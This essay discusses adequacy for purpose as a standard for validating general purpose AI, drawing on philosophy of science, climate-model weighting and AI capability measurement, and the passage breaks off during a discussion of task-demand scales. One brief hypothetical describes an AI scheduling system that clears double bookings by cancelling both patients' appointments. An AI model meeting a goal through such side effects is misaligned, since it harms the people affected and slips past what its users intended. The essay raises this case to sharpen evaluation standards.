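# Adequacy for purpose as a standard for validating general purpose AI systems

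## What validation means, and what makes an AI system general purpose

Validation means showing, with evidence, that a tool is good enough for a stated use. For some tools, the use is easy to state. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might use a computer model of storm surge (the local rise in sea level along a coast when a hurricane is near) only to predict whether the water at certain places will pass a hazardous level during the next 48 hours. To validate the model for this use, someone can gather data on past hurricanes, run the model the way the forecasters run it, and count how often it gives the right answer. People may still disagree about how many hurricanes are enough.

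Suppose a company offers a chatbot for any request a user can type. One user may ask for a retirement poem, and another may ask whether two medicines are safe together. The company can count good answers here too, but a good record on poems is no reason to trust the chatbot about medicines, and the company doesn't know in advance who will ask for what.

Adequacy for purpose, a standard from the philosophy of science, fits the hurricane case well. Roughly, a tool meets the standard if the people who use it, in the way and setting in which they use it, are very likely to reach their goal. The standard is harder to apply to general purpose AI because the sellers don't name one goal. How much harder depends partly on what one means by validation, and scientists and engineers have not always meant the same thing by the word.

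### Validation and verification

Engineers distinguish verifying a product, which means checking that it meets its specification, from validating it, which means checking that it does the job someone wants done. Suppose a town orders a flood alarm that sounds when the river rises above four metres, and the supplier delivers exactly that. The alarm passes verification, but if the streets flood at three and a half metres, it fails validation because the specification was wrong.

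The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the line in the same place for AI. In NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, verification is what a software provider seeks when it wants to know whether its system meets the client's specifications. Validation falls to the organisation that buys a system and needs to know whether it serves the business. The two checks also need different information. A specification is enough for verification, whereas validation, as NIST describes it, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements. On this account a developer can verify a model without leaving the building, but can't validate it without facts that often sit with somebody else. (These are working definitions. By NIST's project page, the plan was still an outline at the end of July 2026.)

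Published definitions also tie validation to a specific use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI risk framework, defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, uses the same words and adds a note that validation gives confidence that "the correct system was built". Both bodies took the wording from a 2015 vocabulary by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and changed some definitions, so anyone putting the phrase into a contract should check the new text.

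The shortest definition comes from measurement science. JCGM's *validation*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines validation as verification against requirements that are "adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water and may also validate for human serum, the liquid part of blood. The procedure measures nitrogen in both cases, but its use on serum needs a separate validation.

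All of these definitions refer to a use, so a supplier who calls an AI system "validated" without naming a use has left out part of the claim. The related phrase "intended purpose" has its own legal meaning in the EU's AI Act.

### The warning of 1994

Some scientists have doubted that anyone can validate a model at all. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is the best-known statement of this doubt. It discusses computer simulations of groundwater and rock chemistry. US agencies were then relying on such models to judge the long-term safety of a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and her co-authors replied that determining this is impossible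 even in theory.

Their argument is partly logical. If a model is right, its output will match the observations, but a match doesn't prove that the model is right. Logicians call the mistake of inferring that it does affirming the consequent. For example, someone who promises to stay home if it rains may also stay home when it's sunny, so finding them at home doesn't prove that it's raining.

There are also concrete ways a wrong model can match the data. Two different models can give the same output, so the data can't show which is right. Two errors inside one model can cancel out, often without the modeller being able to tell. Tuning can produce a match too. Modellers adjust a model to one part of their data and test it on the rest, but they typically find a mismatch and adjust the model again, which makes the test part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues called the resulting fit "forced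 empirical adequacy".

A match with past data also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. An input error too small to notice over the period of the records can grow large over a longer one, and the conditions themselves may change. Hydrologists had already checked the forecasts of groundwater models that fit past data well, and in a review of five such studies, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases, the modellers had used records too short to show the range of conditions that nature could produce. Five studies are few, and groundwater models are very different from chatbots, but AI test sets can have a similar limitation. A test set collected last year contains only what users were asking then. Oreskes and colleagues thought the problem was general and remarked, without arguing it further, that the same no doubt goes for many "artificial intelligence models".

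They still accepted that a model can be confirmed. Each match with observations makes a model somewhat more credible, and many matches of different kinds do so more than a few similar ones, but no number of matches makes it certain. They wanted scientists to describe performance in words like "good", "fair" and "poor", because the word "validated" encourages modellers to announce a positive result. The field did not settle on this view. Rykiel (1996) surveyed the literature on ecological models and found that some researchers considered validation essential and others considered it impossible.

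Much of that disagreement is about the word "validation". If validation means proof that a model is true of the world, Oreskes and her co-authors are right, and nobody should claim it for a simulation or a chatbot. The standards bodies ask only for evidence that a product meets the requirements of a particular use, and past performance can be evidence of that. The warning about the future still applies under this definition, though, because results on old cases support a claim about new ones only to the extent that the new cases resemble the old. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues similarly that in machine learning, a score supports a conclusion about expected performance only together with further assumptions, for instance about how the researchers sampled their test cases.

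### Overall accuracy or suitability for a use

If a model can't be proven true, an evaluator needs another standard for what makes it good. One is overall accuracy, by which a model is better the more completely and correctly it represents its target, with a perfect copy as the ideal. A rival standard is suitability for a use. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2024) names both, along with similarity in relevant respects, and points out that the choice among them determines whether the evaluator has to look at anything beyond the relation between the model and its target.

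In the storm surge case, the most accurate model overall would simulate every current along the coast. If it takes three days to run, it is useless for a 48-hour forecast. A cruder model might run in an hour and get the hazardous levels right nearly every time because its errors, though sizeable, mostly cancel. The forecasters should prefer the cruder model, provided there is reason to think its errors will keep cancelling, which is the assumption the 1994 warning applies to.

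Judging a model by its suitability for a specific purpose also guards against the tendency to trust it on new questions because it has a general reputation for accuracy. For example, a model that has proved suitable for 48-hour surge forecasts has not yet been shown to be suitable for deciding where a town should build its sea wall in fifty years' time.

Oreskes and colleagues had already criticized this standard in their 1994 paper. A team working on Yucca Mountain had proposed that a model need only be "adequate" for a "given purpose", which in their case was compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this begs the question of whether the regulations are adequate. They made a similar complaint about the hydrologist C. F. Tsang's proposal to validate models for a specific process, site or range of conditions. Tsang had noted that uncertain data may make a performance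 criterion impossible to meet, and that the criterion must then be changed to something more plausible but still acceptable. This leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

That objection seems fair, and serious for anyone who reads a supplier's validation report. Whoever writes down the purpose has a large influence on the verdict, and validation is worthless if the purpose is easy enough for any system to meet. The purpose therefore needs as much scrutiny as the test results, though this doesn't show that overall accuracy is the better standard.

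Overall accuracy has a further problem as a standard for AI, because a chatbot has no obvious target to represent accurately. A storm surge model represents water on a coast, but it is unclear what a chatbot represents when it writes a retirement poem. Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, but a hospital learns very little from that number about whether to rely on the model's answers about medicines. People who want a single overall grade for an AI model usually test broad abilities instead, such as "reasoning", and then have to explain what the results mean for a particular user.

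### Models, systems and deployments

Most AI models used to perform only one task. A spam filter sorted mail, and an image classifier put pictures into categories its designers had chosen. The cognitive science encyclopedia OECS contrasts such models, which their builders optimised for a specific task, with large language models, which researchers can evaluate on any task they can put into words. A general purpose AI model is a trained model that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products.

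Few people use a model on its own. A software firm might take a language model trained by another developer and add written instructions, a search tool that looks up treatment guidelines, a filter for unsuitable output and a screen for doctors to work on. The result is an AI system, which in this example drafts discharge letters, the summaries that patients take home from hospital. A hospital's use of this system on its wards, where a doctor reads every draft before signing it, is a deployment. If another hospital bought the same system and let the letters go out unread, that would be a different deployment, and a wrong dose that a doctor in the first hospital would have caught could reach a patient.

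Things can go wrong at any of these levels. The model may invent a diagnosis, the search tool may fetch an outdated guideline, or the ward may be too busy for anyone to read carefully. So evidence about the model doesn't automatically apply to the system, nor does evidence about the system automatically apply to the ward. NIST points out, for example, that an organisation that examines only the model's security will not learn how secure the system is, because it has left out the infrastructure around the model. Knowledge is also divided between the people involved. A model's developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the developer's technical insight.

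A general purpose model can be part of a product with a single use. A letter-drafting system, for example, does one job, even if its model could do many others. A chatbot that lets people use the model for anything it can do is itself a general purpose system.

People who vouch for such products often use benchmarks and safety cases. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare models. OECS gives the example of a small benchmark with 1,000 multiplication problems using three-digit numbers, scored by the share of correct answers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It may cite benchmark scores, but it must also explain why they are relevant to that use.

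*Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes how models are quickly saturating the standard tests of narrow tasks, so attention is moving to general-purpose abilities. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether the results show signs of intelligence. A hospital that buys the letter-drafting system can ignore that disagreement and check the letters. The company with the chatbot can't list everything it would need to check. If validation is always for a purpose, what can anyone validate when the purposes are open-ended?

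## What it means for a tool to be adequate for a purpose

Whether anyone can validate a tool with open-ended purposes depends on what makes a tool adequate for a single purpose. Scientists have recommended judging models by their purposes since at least the 1970s, but they mostly didn't define "adequate". Parker gave definitions in a 2020 article.

On her account, a purpose is a goal. The goal may be to learn something, such as whether the water will pass a hazardous level, or to do something practical, such as protect a town. Even then, people usually use the model to learn something that helps them reach the practical goal. A goal can also include limits on how someone reaches it. For example, a forecaster may want to get the prediction right for roughly the right reasons rather than by luck.

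### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Asking whether a model is adequate means asking something like "Can the model be used to do the job?" Parker points out that people can mean several things by this question.

On a very weak reading, a tool is adequate if someone could use it in some way that at least sometimes achieves the goal. Almost any tool meets this standard, so a stopped clock is adequate for telling the time, and a chatbot is adequate for giving advice about two medicines if it is correct once in fifty tries. Parker sets this reading aside as less interesting for scientific practice, but it matters when a developer wants to show that nobody could use a system to do serious harm.

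On a stronger reading, a tool is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion leads the user to reach the goal. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950. If the model leads her to conclude correctly that they did, it was adequate in that instance, even if she would often go wrong when using it in a similar way to explain other changes in the climate. A buyer can therefore infer little from one such success about whether the tool will work the next time.

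Buyers usually care about reliability, which is the sense of adequacy used in the rest of this discussion. A tool M is adequate for a purpose P in a type of use C if and only if people who use M in instances of C are very likely to achieve P. An evaluator specifies C by naming the users, how they use the tool and the range of circumstances. In the storm surge example, C covers the forecasters following their usual procedure with the power on and in a climate like today's. If the model is adequate, they are very likely to be right whenever they use it this way.

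Parker lets the probability that counts as "very likely" vary with the importance of the goal, and doesn't say whether that probability is a long-run frequency or some kind of tendency in the setup. Someone therefore has to choose a number, and no fact about the tool determines which number to choose.

The definition also covers what would happen if people used the tool, so a model that nobody has used yet can be adequate. An evaluator can therefore ask about adequacy in several contexts. Parker separates adequacy in practice, which concerns the way people actually use a model, from adequacy in principle, which might concern highly competent and careful users with an ideal method and favourable conditions. A hospital with tired staff needs to know about adequacy in practice, but a demonstration in which the supplier's own engineers type the requests is mostly evidence about adequacy in principle.

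Luck can explain one success, but it is a poor explanation of reliable success over a wide range of cases. If forecasters nearly always get the surge right, the model probably has properties that help them do so, such as representing the relevant physical processes accurately enough. Parker adds that the context must not be so narrow that it covers only a few possible uses. Someone who defines the context as the ten cases they happened to try is again only counting individual successes.

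Parker and the philosopher Alisa Bokulich later described a further sense of adequacy, for data rather than models. In their example, from *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (2021), a meteorologist estimates a year's rainfall by adding up the weekly readings from a rain gauge. Wind blows some of the rain past the gauge, so the total is off by 8%. That is good enough if the goal is to get within 10%, but not if it is to get within 5%. If she also has wind records and a reliable equation relating wind speed to lost rain, she can correct the readings and get within 5%. The data are then adequate for that goal given her resources, even though they were inadequate when she simply added them up. This sense is more demanding than the weak notion because it concerns what a particular user could do with what she actually has.

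### Degrees of fitness

A tool is either adequate for a purpose or not, but many goals can be met to different degrees. For these goals, Parker defines fitness for purpose, using the example of a model for teaching world geography to high school students in Illinois. Any increase in their knowledge counts as some success, but a larger increase is better. An evaluator can rank the possible achievements from the minimum acceptable to the most that anyone wants, written as {P_min, …, P_max}. The higher the achievement a tool is adequate for, the fitter it is. If students who use one model almost always gain at least ten points on a test, and students who use another almost always gain at least five, the first model is fitter. This comparison holds even when the two groups use their models in different settings, provided the ranking of achievements is the same.

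A tool can be better than every rival and still be inadequate, because even the best may fall short of P_min, the minimum required for adequacy. The ranking must also be based on how well the tools achieve the purpose in question. If a chatbot beats its competitors at school geography quizzes, this shows that it is fitter for answering quizzes, but it would take a further argument to show that it is fitter for teaching.

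### What a model has to suit

For Parker, an adequate model must jointly suit its target (the part of the world it represents), its user, the methodology, the circumstances and the goal. She calls this combination a problem space. The goal is the thing to achieve, the other four are constraints, and an adequate model is a solution to the problem. Other philosophers who write about models have mostly discussed the relation between a model and its target, which Parker treats as only part of adequacy.

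Her examples of failure show why considering the target alone isn't enough. A mathematical model may have very accurate equations but be too complex for its users to find the explanation they were looking for, which is a mismatch with the user. A computer model may contain a simplification that magnifies the errors forecasters commonly make when they estimate the starting conditions from data. This is a mismatch with the methodology, and forecasters who estimate the starting conditions another way might use the same model successfully. A physical model built for teaching may be so sensitive that vibrations in the room disrupt it, which is a mismatch with the circumstances.

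Parker claims that how a model should represent its target can itself depend on who is using it and how. For the users who couldn't follow the accurate equations, cruder equations might explain more. This claim is stronger than saying that practical features such as speed and cost matter alongside accuracy.

A study of the Rhine delta shows how the constraints combine. Haasnoot and colleagues (2014) built a model to help the Dutch government screen and rank water policies to the end of the century. It had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, and fast enough for the team to try many policies within a five-year programme. They chose a fast structure and accepted errors as long as they were too small to matter to the decision-makers. They also valued the model's transparency, because they wanted to explore the options with the people affected.

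Even a complete description of the problem space rarely narrows the choice to one design. To learn whether a new drug relieves symptoms better than an old one, one scientist may use mice and another may simulate how the drug binds to molecules. Both models can be adequate, for different reasons. So an evaluator often can't grade a tool part by part. A large error in one component is harmless if another component reliably offsets it, or if users correct for it afterwards, as weather forecasters do when they adjust a model's output for known biases.

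### The climate models that ran too hot

Climate scientists recently had to apply this kind of reasoning to some of their best models. CMIP6 is the sixth round of a project that compares simulations from research groups around the world. Some of its models had a very high climate sensitivity, meaning they warmed a great deal for each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of the CMIP6 models warmed by more than 5°C per doubling, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, judged from several lines of evidence that the true figure was likely between 2.5°C and 4°C.

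According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference paper in the philosophy of science, the hot models posed a dilemma. They represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did more than acceptably well on a range of performance measures, and their developers thought them at least as good as the earlier models. The usual practice, known as "model democracy", was to give each state-of-the-art model equal weight. But some of the hot models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing its climate.

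Scientists responded by giving the hot models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, while keeping them for some other variables. This lowered the warming estimates substantially. Carbon Brief reports that the IPCC's assessed projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario. Discarding the hot models altogether would have had a drawback, though, because a model that is wrong about the pace of warming may still be informative about other things, such as drought. Projections of drought in the southwest of North America, for example, differ widely between models for reasons that have little to do with climate sensitivity.

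Researchers can also examine each simulated world at 2°C of warming, whatever year it reaches that level. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but its simulation of the world at that temperature is still usable for many variables. This method doesn't tell a government when to expect 2°C, and the speed of warming matters for some variables. Hot models are also useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, since Carbon Brief puts the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%.

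Researchers even used the hot models to improve the estimate of warming itself. In Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin describes a 2020 study by Tokarska and colleagues, who plotted how much each model had warmed in recent decades against how much it would warm by the time carbon dioxide had gradually doubled. Models that had already warmed more also tended to warm more later. This pattern allowed the team to focus on the models that matched past observations, which cut nearly 1°C from the top of the range. The hot models didn't enter the final estimate directly, but they helped establish the pattern used to produce it.

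The hot models were inaccurate about sensitivity, and a defender of overall accuracy could point out that we can say so without mentioning purposes. But to decide whether to use them, a drought researcher also needs to know whether that inaccuracy matters to the question about drought. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, sees the new methods of weighting models as in line with judging fitness for purpose, and describes the field as only beginning to move away from weighting all models equally.

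### Four objections

It is hard to show that a tool suits all five things at once, and the philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that evaluators of climate models can do it. For example, it seems unclear whether any climate model is adequate for predicting long-term changes to within stated margins of error. Katzav would rather evaluators ask whether a model's results are "real possibilities", which are roughly outcomes we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that this is still a question about adequacy for purpose, where the purpose is to reveal possibilities. More generally, she recommends that evaluators who can't tell whether a tool is adequate for one goal look for an easier goal that is still of interest.

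The reply works as a defence of the standard, but the easier goal may not help the user much. Suppose climate models project between 1.4°C and 3.1°C of warming for some scenario. On the possibility reading, this means only that nobody can rule out warming in that range, which leaves open whether warming outside it is possible. Parker reports that critics find such statements unhelpful to decision makers and think they understate what scientists know. A hospital could lower its goal for discharge letters in the same way. If it can't establish that the letters are safe to send unread, it can ask whether they are adequate as first drafts for a doctor to correct. That helps only if correcting the letters takes less time than writing them. If nobody can show that a tool is adequate for any purpose of interest, Parker regards this as an unfortunate fact about the evidence. That seems right, since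 a standard that avoided this result would let tools pass when nobody knows whether they work.

Another objection is that the standard suits only applied science, because scientists sometimes just want an accurate representation. Parker answers that accurate representation can itself be the purpose. She also allows evaluators to study a model's accuracy first and consider later what the model would be good for. This answer is fair, but it means that almost any evaluation of a model counts as judging it for some purpose. The standard then constrains evaluators mainly by requiring them to state the purpose.

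Under this standard, a highly faithful model can be inadequate because its users misunderstand it. This may seem to blame the model for their failure, but Parker replies that the verdict covers only those users in that context, and that the same model may be adequate elsewhere. Such a verdict can be useful because scientists often want to know whether they will succeed with the imperfect method they have. It also doesn't imply that the model should be fixed, as training the users may be the better remedy. If a hospital is in dispute with its supplier, a finding of inadequacy therefore doesn't settle who was at fault.

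Finally, some people suspect that the standard hides the importance of accuracy. They argue that practical limits will fade as computers get faster, and that in the long run only the quality of the representation will matter. Parker agrees that faithful models are often desirable, but some limits, such as what a person can take in, may well persist. Greater realism in one part of a complicated model also doesn't guarantee more accurate results. O'Loughlin, writing for Yale Climate Connections, describes a modelling group that made the clouds in its climate model more realistic, expecting better simulations of how temperature responds to carbon dioxide. The simulations got worse, and the group needed several months of testing to find out why.

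### Where value judgements come in

The verdict on a tool depends heavily on which purpose people choose, and that choice involves value judgements. To explain where these judgements enter, Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, start from an old dispute about whether social and ethical values should play a role in assessing scientific claims. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they should, because how sure a scientist must be before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For instance, accepting that a batch of buckles is sound requires more evidence if they are for seat belts than if they are for trouser belts.

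Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that a scientist who follows this advice may have to accept and reject the same statement at once. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that a physician might be considering for a child and a veterinarian for a monkey. Lusk and Elliott's solution is to split the statement into separate claims, one that the finding about the buckles is adequate for making trouser belts and another that it's adequate for making seat belts. A scientist can accept one and reject the other without contradiction, and each claim makes clear which mistakes would matter.

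Lusk and Elliott's most useful case is a faster way of assessing toxic chemicals that California tried. It made slightly more errors than the standard method, both by condemning harmless chemicals and by clearing harmful ones, but it was far faster. The standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market awaiting assessment. If the purpose is effective regulation, speed is part of what makes a method adequate, and a highly accurate method can fail because it is slow. They conclude that there is no need to ask whether speed "trumps" accuracy, because an adequate method must have enough of both. When two methods are both adequate, choosing between them means ranking combinations of speed and accuracy, which is a judgement of fitness.

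Values enter when people choose the purpose, decide how likely success must be, and rank the possible achievements. Whether a tool meets the resulting standard then looks like a question of fact. Lusk and Elliott hope that this could partly reconcile those who want values kept out of scientific assessment with those who think that is impossible. They expect some critics to object that an evaluator can also be wrong about adequacy, which again raises the question of how sure the evaluator must be. They suggest that the meaning of "very likely" could cover part of that question. That doesn't seem to be enough, because how often a tool must succeed is separate from how confident an evaluator must be that it succeeds that often. A hospital might demand that 99 letters in 100 be free of serious errors and still have to decide how much evidence to require.

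### When makers and users are different people

The definitions assume that someone can bring together the facts about the tool and the facts about its use. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that this is not always possible. Wallis challenges Bokulich and Parker's view that scientists should judge data, too, by their adequacy for particular purposes. Wallis uses an example from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of communities of microbes, to argue that adequacy for purpose can fail to be a good tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separated from the people who use them.

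The people who generate a dataset can't check it against goals they have never heard of, and those who download it may not know how it was processed. Even so, data collected for one purpose can sometimes serve another. Bokulich and Parker describe how scientists measured small changes in gravity using readings from the motion sensors that kept the Mars rover Curiosity upright. From these changes they inferred that the rock beneath the rover had a low density, which was evidence about how a nearby mountain had formed. To do this, they had to recalibrate the readings and correct for factors that hadn't mattered for steering. Bokulich and Parker therefore recommend that datasets carry a record of their original purpose and later changes, to help new users see which errors the collectors took care to avoid and which probably remain.

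Records help only users who have a reason to read them. Winsberg (2025) argues that research funders increasingly require climate projections in fields such as health, agriculture and fisheries. Researchers then apply models designed for global, long-term analysis to short-term, regional questions for which no one has validated them. The funders mean no harm, but they reward researchers for not asking whether the models are adequate.

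The developer of a general purpose AI model and the hospitals that use it are in much the same position as these makers and users of data. A written history would be harder to use here than it was with the rover or the rain gauge, because a hospital has no equation for invented diagnoses like the one the meteorologist had for lost rain.

This is a problem more for applying the standard than for defining it. Whether the doctors on a ward are very likely to end up with correct letters doesn't depend on whether any one party can find out. But a buyer needs a standard that somebody can apply. If Wallis is right, a developer that doesn't know its customers' purposes isn't in a position to say that a model is "fit for purpose" in general. The customer can say so only with information from the developer or tests of its own.

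### Tools that represent nothing in particular

Parker intends her definitions to cover scientific models, other tools, and larger systems that contain a model, such as a whole forecasting system. Lusk and Elliott extend the approach to theories and measuring instruments. Newtonian mechanics, for example, may be adequate for designing bridges. But they are still discussing scientific activities that attempt to represent the world, and using a chatbot to write a retirement poem is not such an activity.

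The definitions of adequacy need no change, because they refer to a tool, a purpose and a type of use, but not to a target. Even a corkscrew could meet them. Parker brings in the target only when explaining what makes a model adequate. Philosophers debate how central the target should be even for scientific models. In *Representation and Artefactualism*, Sartori (2026) discusses philosophers who stress that models are artefacts, things that people make, and who criticise the traditional focus on representation. Sartori looks for a way to combine the two views.

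An AI system's output may or may not have a target that it represents. The target of a discharge letter is the patient's stay in hospital, and a doctor can check the letter against the patient's record. But this target belongs to the letter and changes with every patient, so it makes little sense to ask how faithfully the underlying model represents its target. A retirement poem offers nothing comparable to check. There is still a user, a way of using the chatbot, a set of circumstances and a goal, but success has to be judged entirely by the goal, for example that the retiring colleague is pleased.

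When a tool has no target to represent, its users also lose a reason to trust it. If a storm surge model works because it represents the processes that drive the water, forecasters have some basis for judging whether it will keep working when the coast or the climate changes. Nobody has a similar explanation ready for why a chatbot's poems please people, so the case for its adequacy has to depend more on tests in the conditions of use.

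Systems that act raise a further difficulty. Parker notes that the user, never the tool, achieves the purpose or fails to. With a forecast, the user looks at the output and then decides what to do. If a clinic lets an AI system fix double bookings in its calendar on its own, the clinic is still the user, but nobody checks the changes before they take effect. The same system might be adequate when a receptionist approves each change and inadequate when it works alone, because the clinic is using it differently.

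Under the definitions, a tool is adequate if its users are very likely to reach their goal, whatever its side effects. This rarely matters for a storm surge model, which can't affect the water. But the system at the clinic could remove every double booking by cancelling both patients' appointments. Parker's account lets a purpose include limits on how someone achieves it, so the clinic can add that no patient should lose an appointment. However, someone at the clinic has to think of that limit, and any others that matter, before the system is judged adequate.

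## Deciding whether an open-ended system can be validated

Suppose a government ministry buys a chatbot that its staff may use for anything, and asks an assessor to validate it. Before she plans any tests, she has to decide whether tests could support any claim about it. Some safety engineers would say she can validate only particular deployments. Some researchers think she can measure the model's general abilities and use them to predict how it will do on new tasks. She could also check the model against a published specification, as chip makers do, regardless of what people use it for. Or she could assess only whether the model could help someone do serious harm.

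### Validating only deployments

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) supports the deployment view with a comparison to aviation. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements. They do not certify a "generic" vehicle for every domain, and Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to assume that evaluators of AI must first work out how to test a general model for every conceivable task. Anyone who deploys such a model in several fields should assess the risks of each intended use, because the same fault can have different consequences. For example, an invented drug dose does no harm in a film script but could kill a patient if it appears in a discharge letter.

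Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, reaches a similar conclusion from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures. Dobbe argues that engineers can study the reliability of a single component, but only a whole system can be called safe. For example, a very accurate face recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. Flying can be safe even though weather models are sometimes wrong, because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe therefore calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and suggests that it would be better to build simpler tools for many safety-critical settings.

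Policing is the clearest example of what an assessor loses when nobody has fixed the task. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that developers can't build a narrow tool, such as one that matches faces, without defining the task, collecting labelled examples and measuring errors. They can then compare error rates across ethnic groups, vary the inputs to see which ones matter, and say where the tool's contribution ends and the officer's responsibility begins.

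All four of these checks weaken when an officer asks a general model to summarise a witness statement:

- **Accuracy:** there is no agreed standard for a correct summary, and one in which every sentence is true can still mislead by leaving something out.
- **Bias:** it may lie in the wording, for instance if the model describes one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", which a comparison of error rates would miss.
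- **Explainability:** the model will give a fluent justification that may have little to do with how it produced the summary.
- **Accountability:** the officer can't properly take responsibility for the summary without going back to the statement, and reading the statement was the work that the model was supposed to save.

These are good reasons not to certify a system for "police use" in general. But Relins and Birks also want assessors to treat any product built on a general model as general purpose, "however narrow its packaged task appears", even if the model only copies fields out of free text. That seems too strong, at least for accuracy. A police force that uses a model to copy dates and addresses out of reports can label 2,000 reports by hand and count the errors, for each group separately if it likes, as it would with a narrow tool. Reviewing also sometimes takes much less work than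 writing, since a doctor may spot a wrong dose in a letter without writing it. The force would still lack a good account of why the model gets the dates right, so it would have little to go on when a new kind of report arrives. Relins and Birks themselves call evaluation for specific policing contexts "a concrete and achievable standard", and want forces to pause operational use until someone has met it.

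More seriously, the deployment view doesn't help the ministry much, because the ministry is deploying an open-ended chatbot. Assessing the risk of each intended use requires someone to specify the uses in advance, but the staff invent new ones every day. A developer also has to decide whether to release a model before any deployments exist. So even someone who accepts the aviation argument has reason to want evidence about a model that will carry over from one use to another.

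### Measuring generality

One way to get such evidence would be to measure breadth itself. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should stop asking how intelligent a model is and ask how well it performs across tasks. In their comparisons, models that did better on puzzle tests of intelligence were not reliably the ones that people preferred or that did better on practical tasks. They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance:

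E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the model's performance on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over the tasks that might come up.

This definition requires no theory of intelligence and no fixed list of important tasks, but somebody has to choose Q. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's requests are easy, such as requests for poems, and it succeeds on 99% of them. The other 2% are about medicines, and it succeeds on half of those. Its generality is 0.980, and would fall only to 0.976 if its success rate on medicines fell to 30%.

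Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average score can hide where a model fails. They also want evaluators to plot success against difficulty, to distinguish a model that fails only on the hardest tasks from one that fails on trivial ones. This helps, but a single difficulty scale doesn't show whether the tasks a model fails are in poetry or pharmacology.

In one of their bounds, the error in estimating E_G has one part that shrinks as evaluators test more examples of each task and another that shrinks only as they test more tasks. Even a million questions from the same ten exams would not reduce the second part. The bound also assumes that evaluators drew their tasks at random from Q, but they can't sample uses that nobody has thought of yet.

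### What having an ability means

Predicting success on new tasks requires some idea of what the model is able to do, in addition to an average score. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". To avoid assuming that models have intentions, they say a model is "trying" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at that task.

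One test is to vary the question. If a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes, and stay the same when the user asks for "the sum" of the same numbers instead. A model instructed to output 57 for every question answers the original correctly but fails this test. A model that has memorised a benchmark also fails when the new question wasn't in its training data.

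Ability in this sense falls well short of adequacy. A model has an ability if there is some set of background conditions (the wording of the prompt, the settings, the surrounding software) in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, and evaluators discard the outputs on which it wasn't trying. Suppose that, with the best prompt, a model attempts a proper discharge letter for 80 out of 100 patients and gets 79 right, but copies out a blank template for the other 20. It's fair to say that the model is able to write discharge letters, even though 21 of the 100 letters the hospital gets are bad.

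Harding and Sharadin allow for a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability. To assess it, the evaluator tests the model on the mix of cases it will be used on, and holds fixed whatever the users can't change. The result is much closer to what a hospital needs to know, but the evaluator again has to know the deployment.

### Rating tasks by the demands they make

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to predict success on new tasks. It rates every test question by what it demands and each model by the demands it can meet, then compares the two.

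They began by writing 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved without her knowing may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. They also measured how hard each answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

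The language model GPT-4o then rated each of 16,108 questions, drawn from 20 benchmarks, on every scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters.

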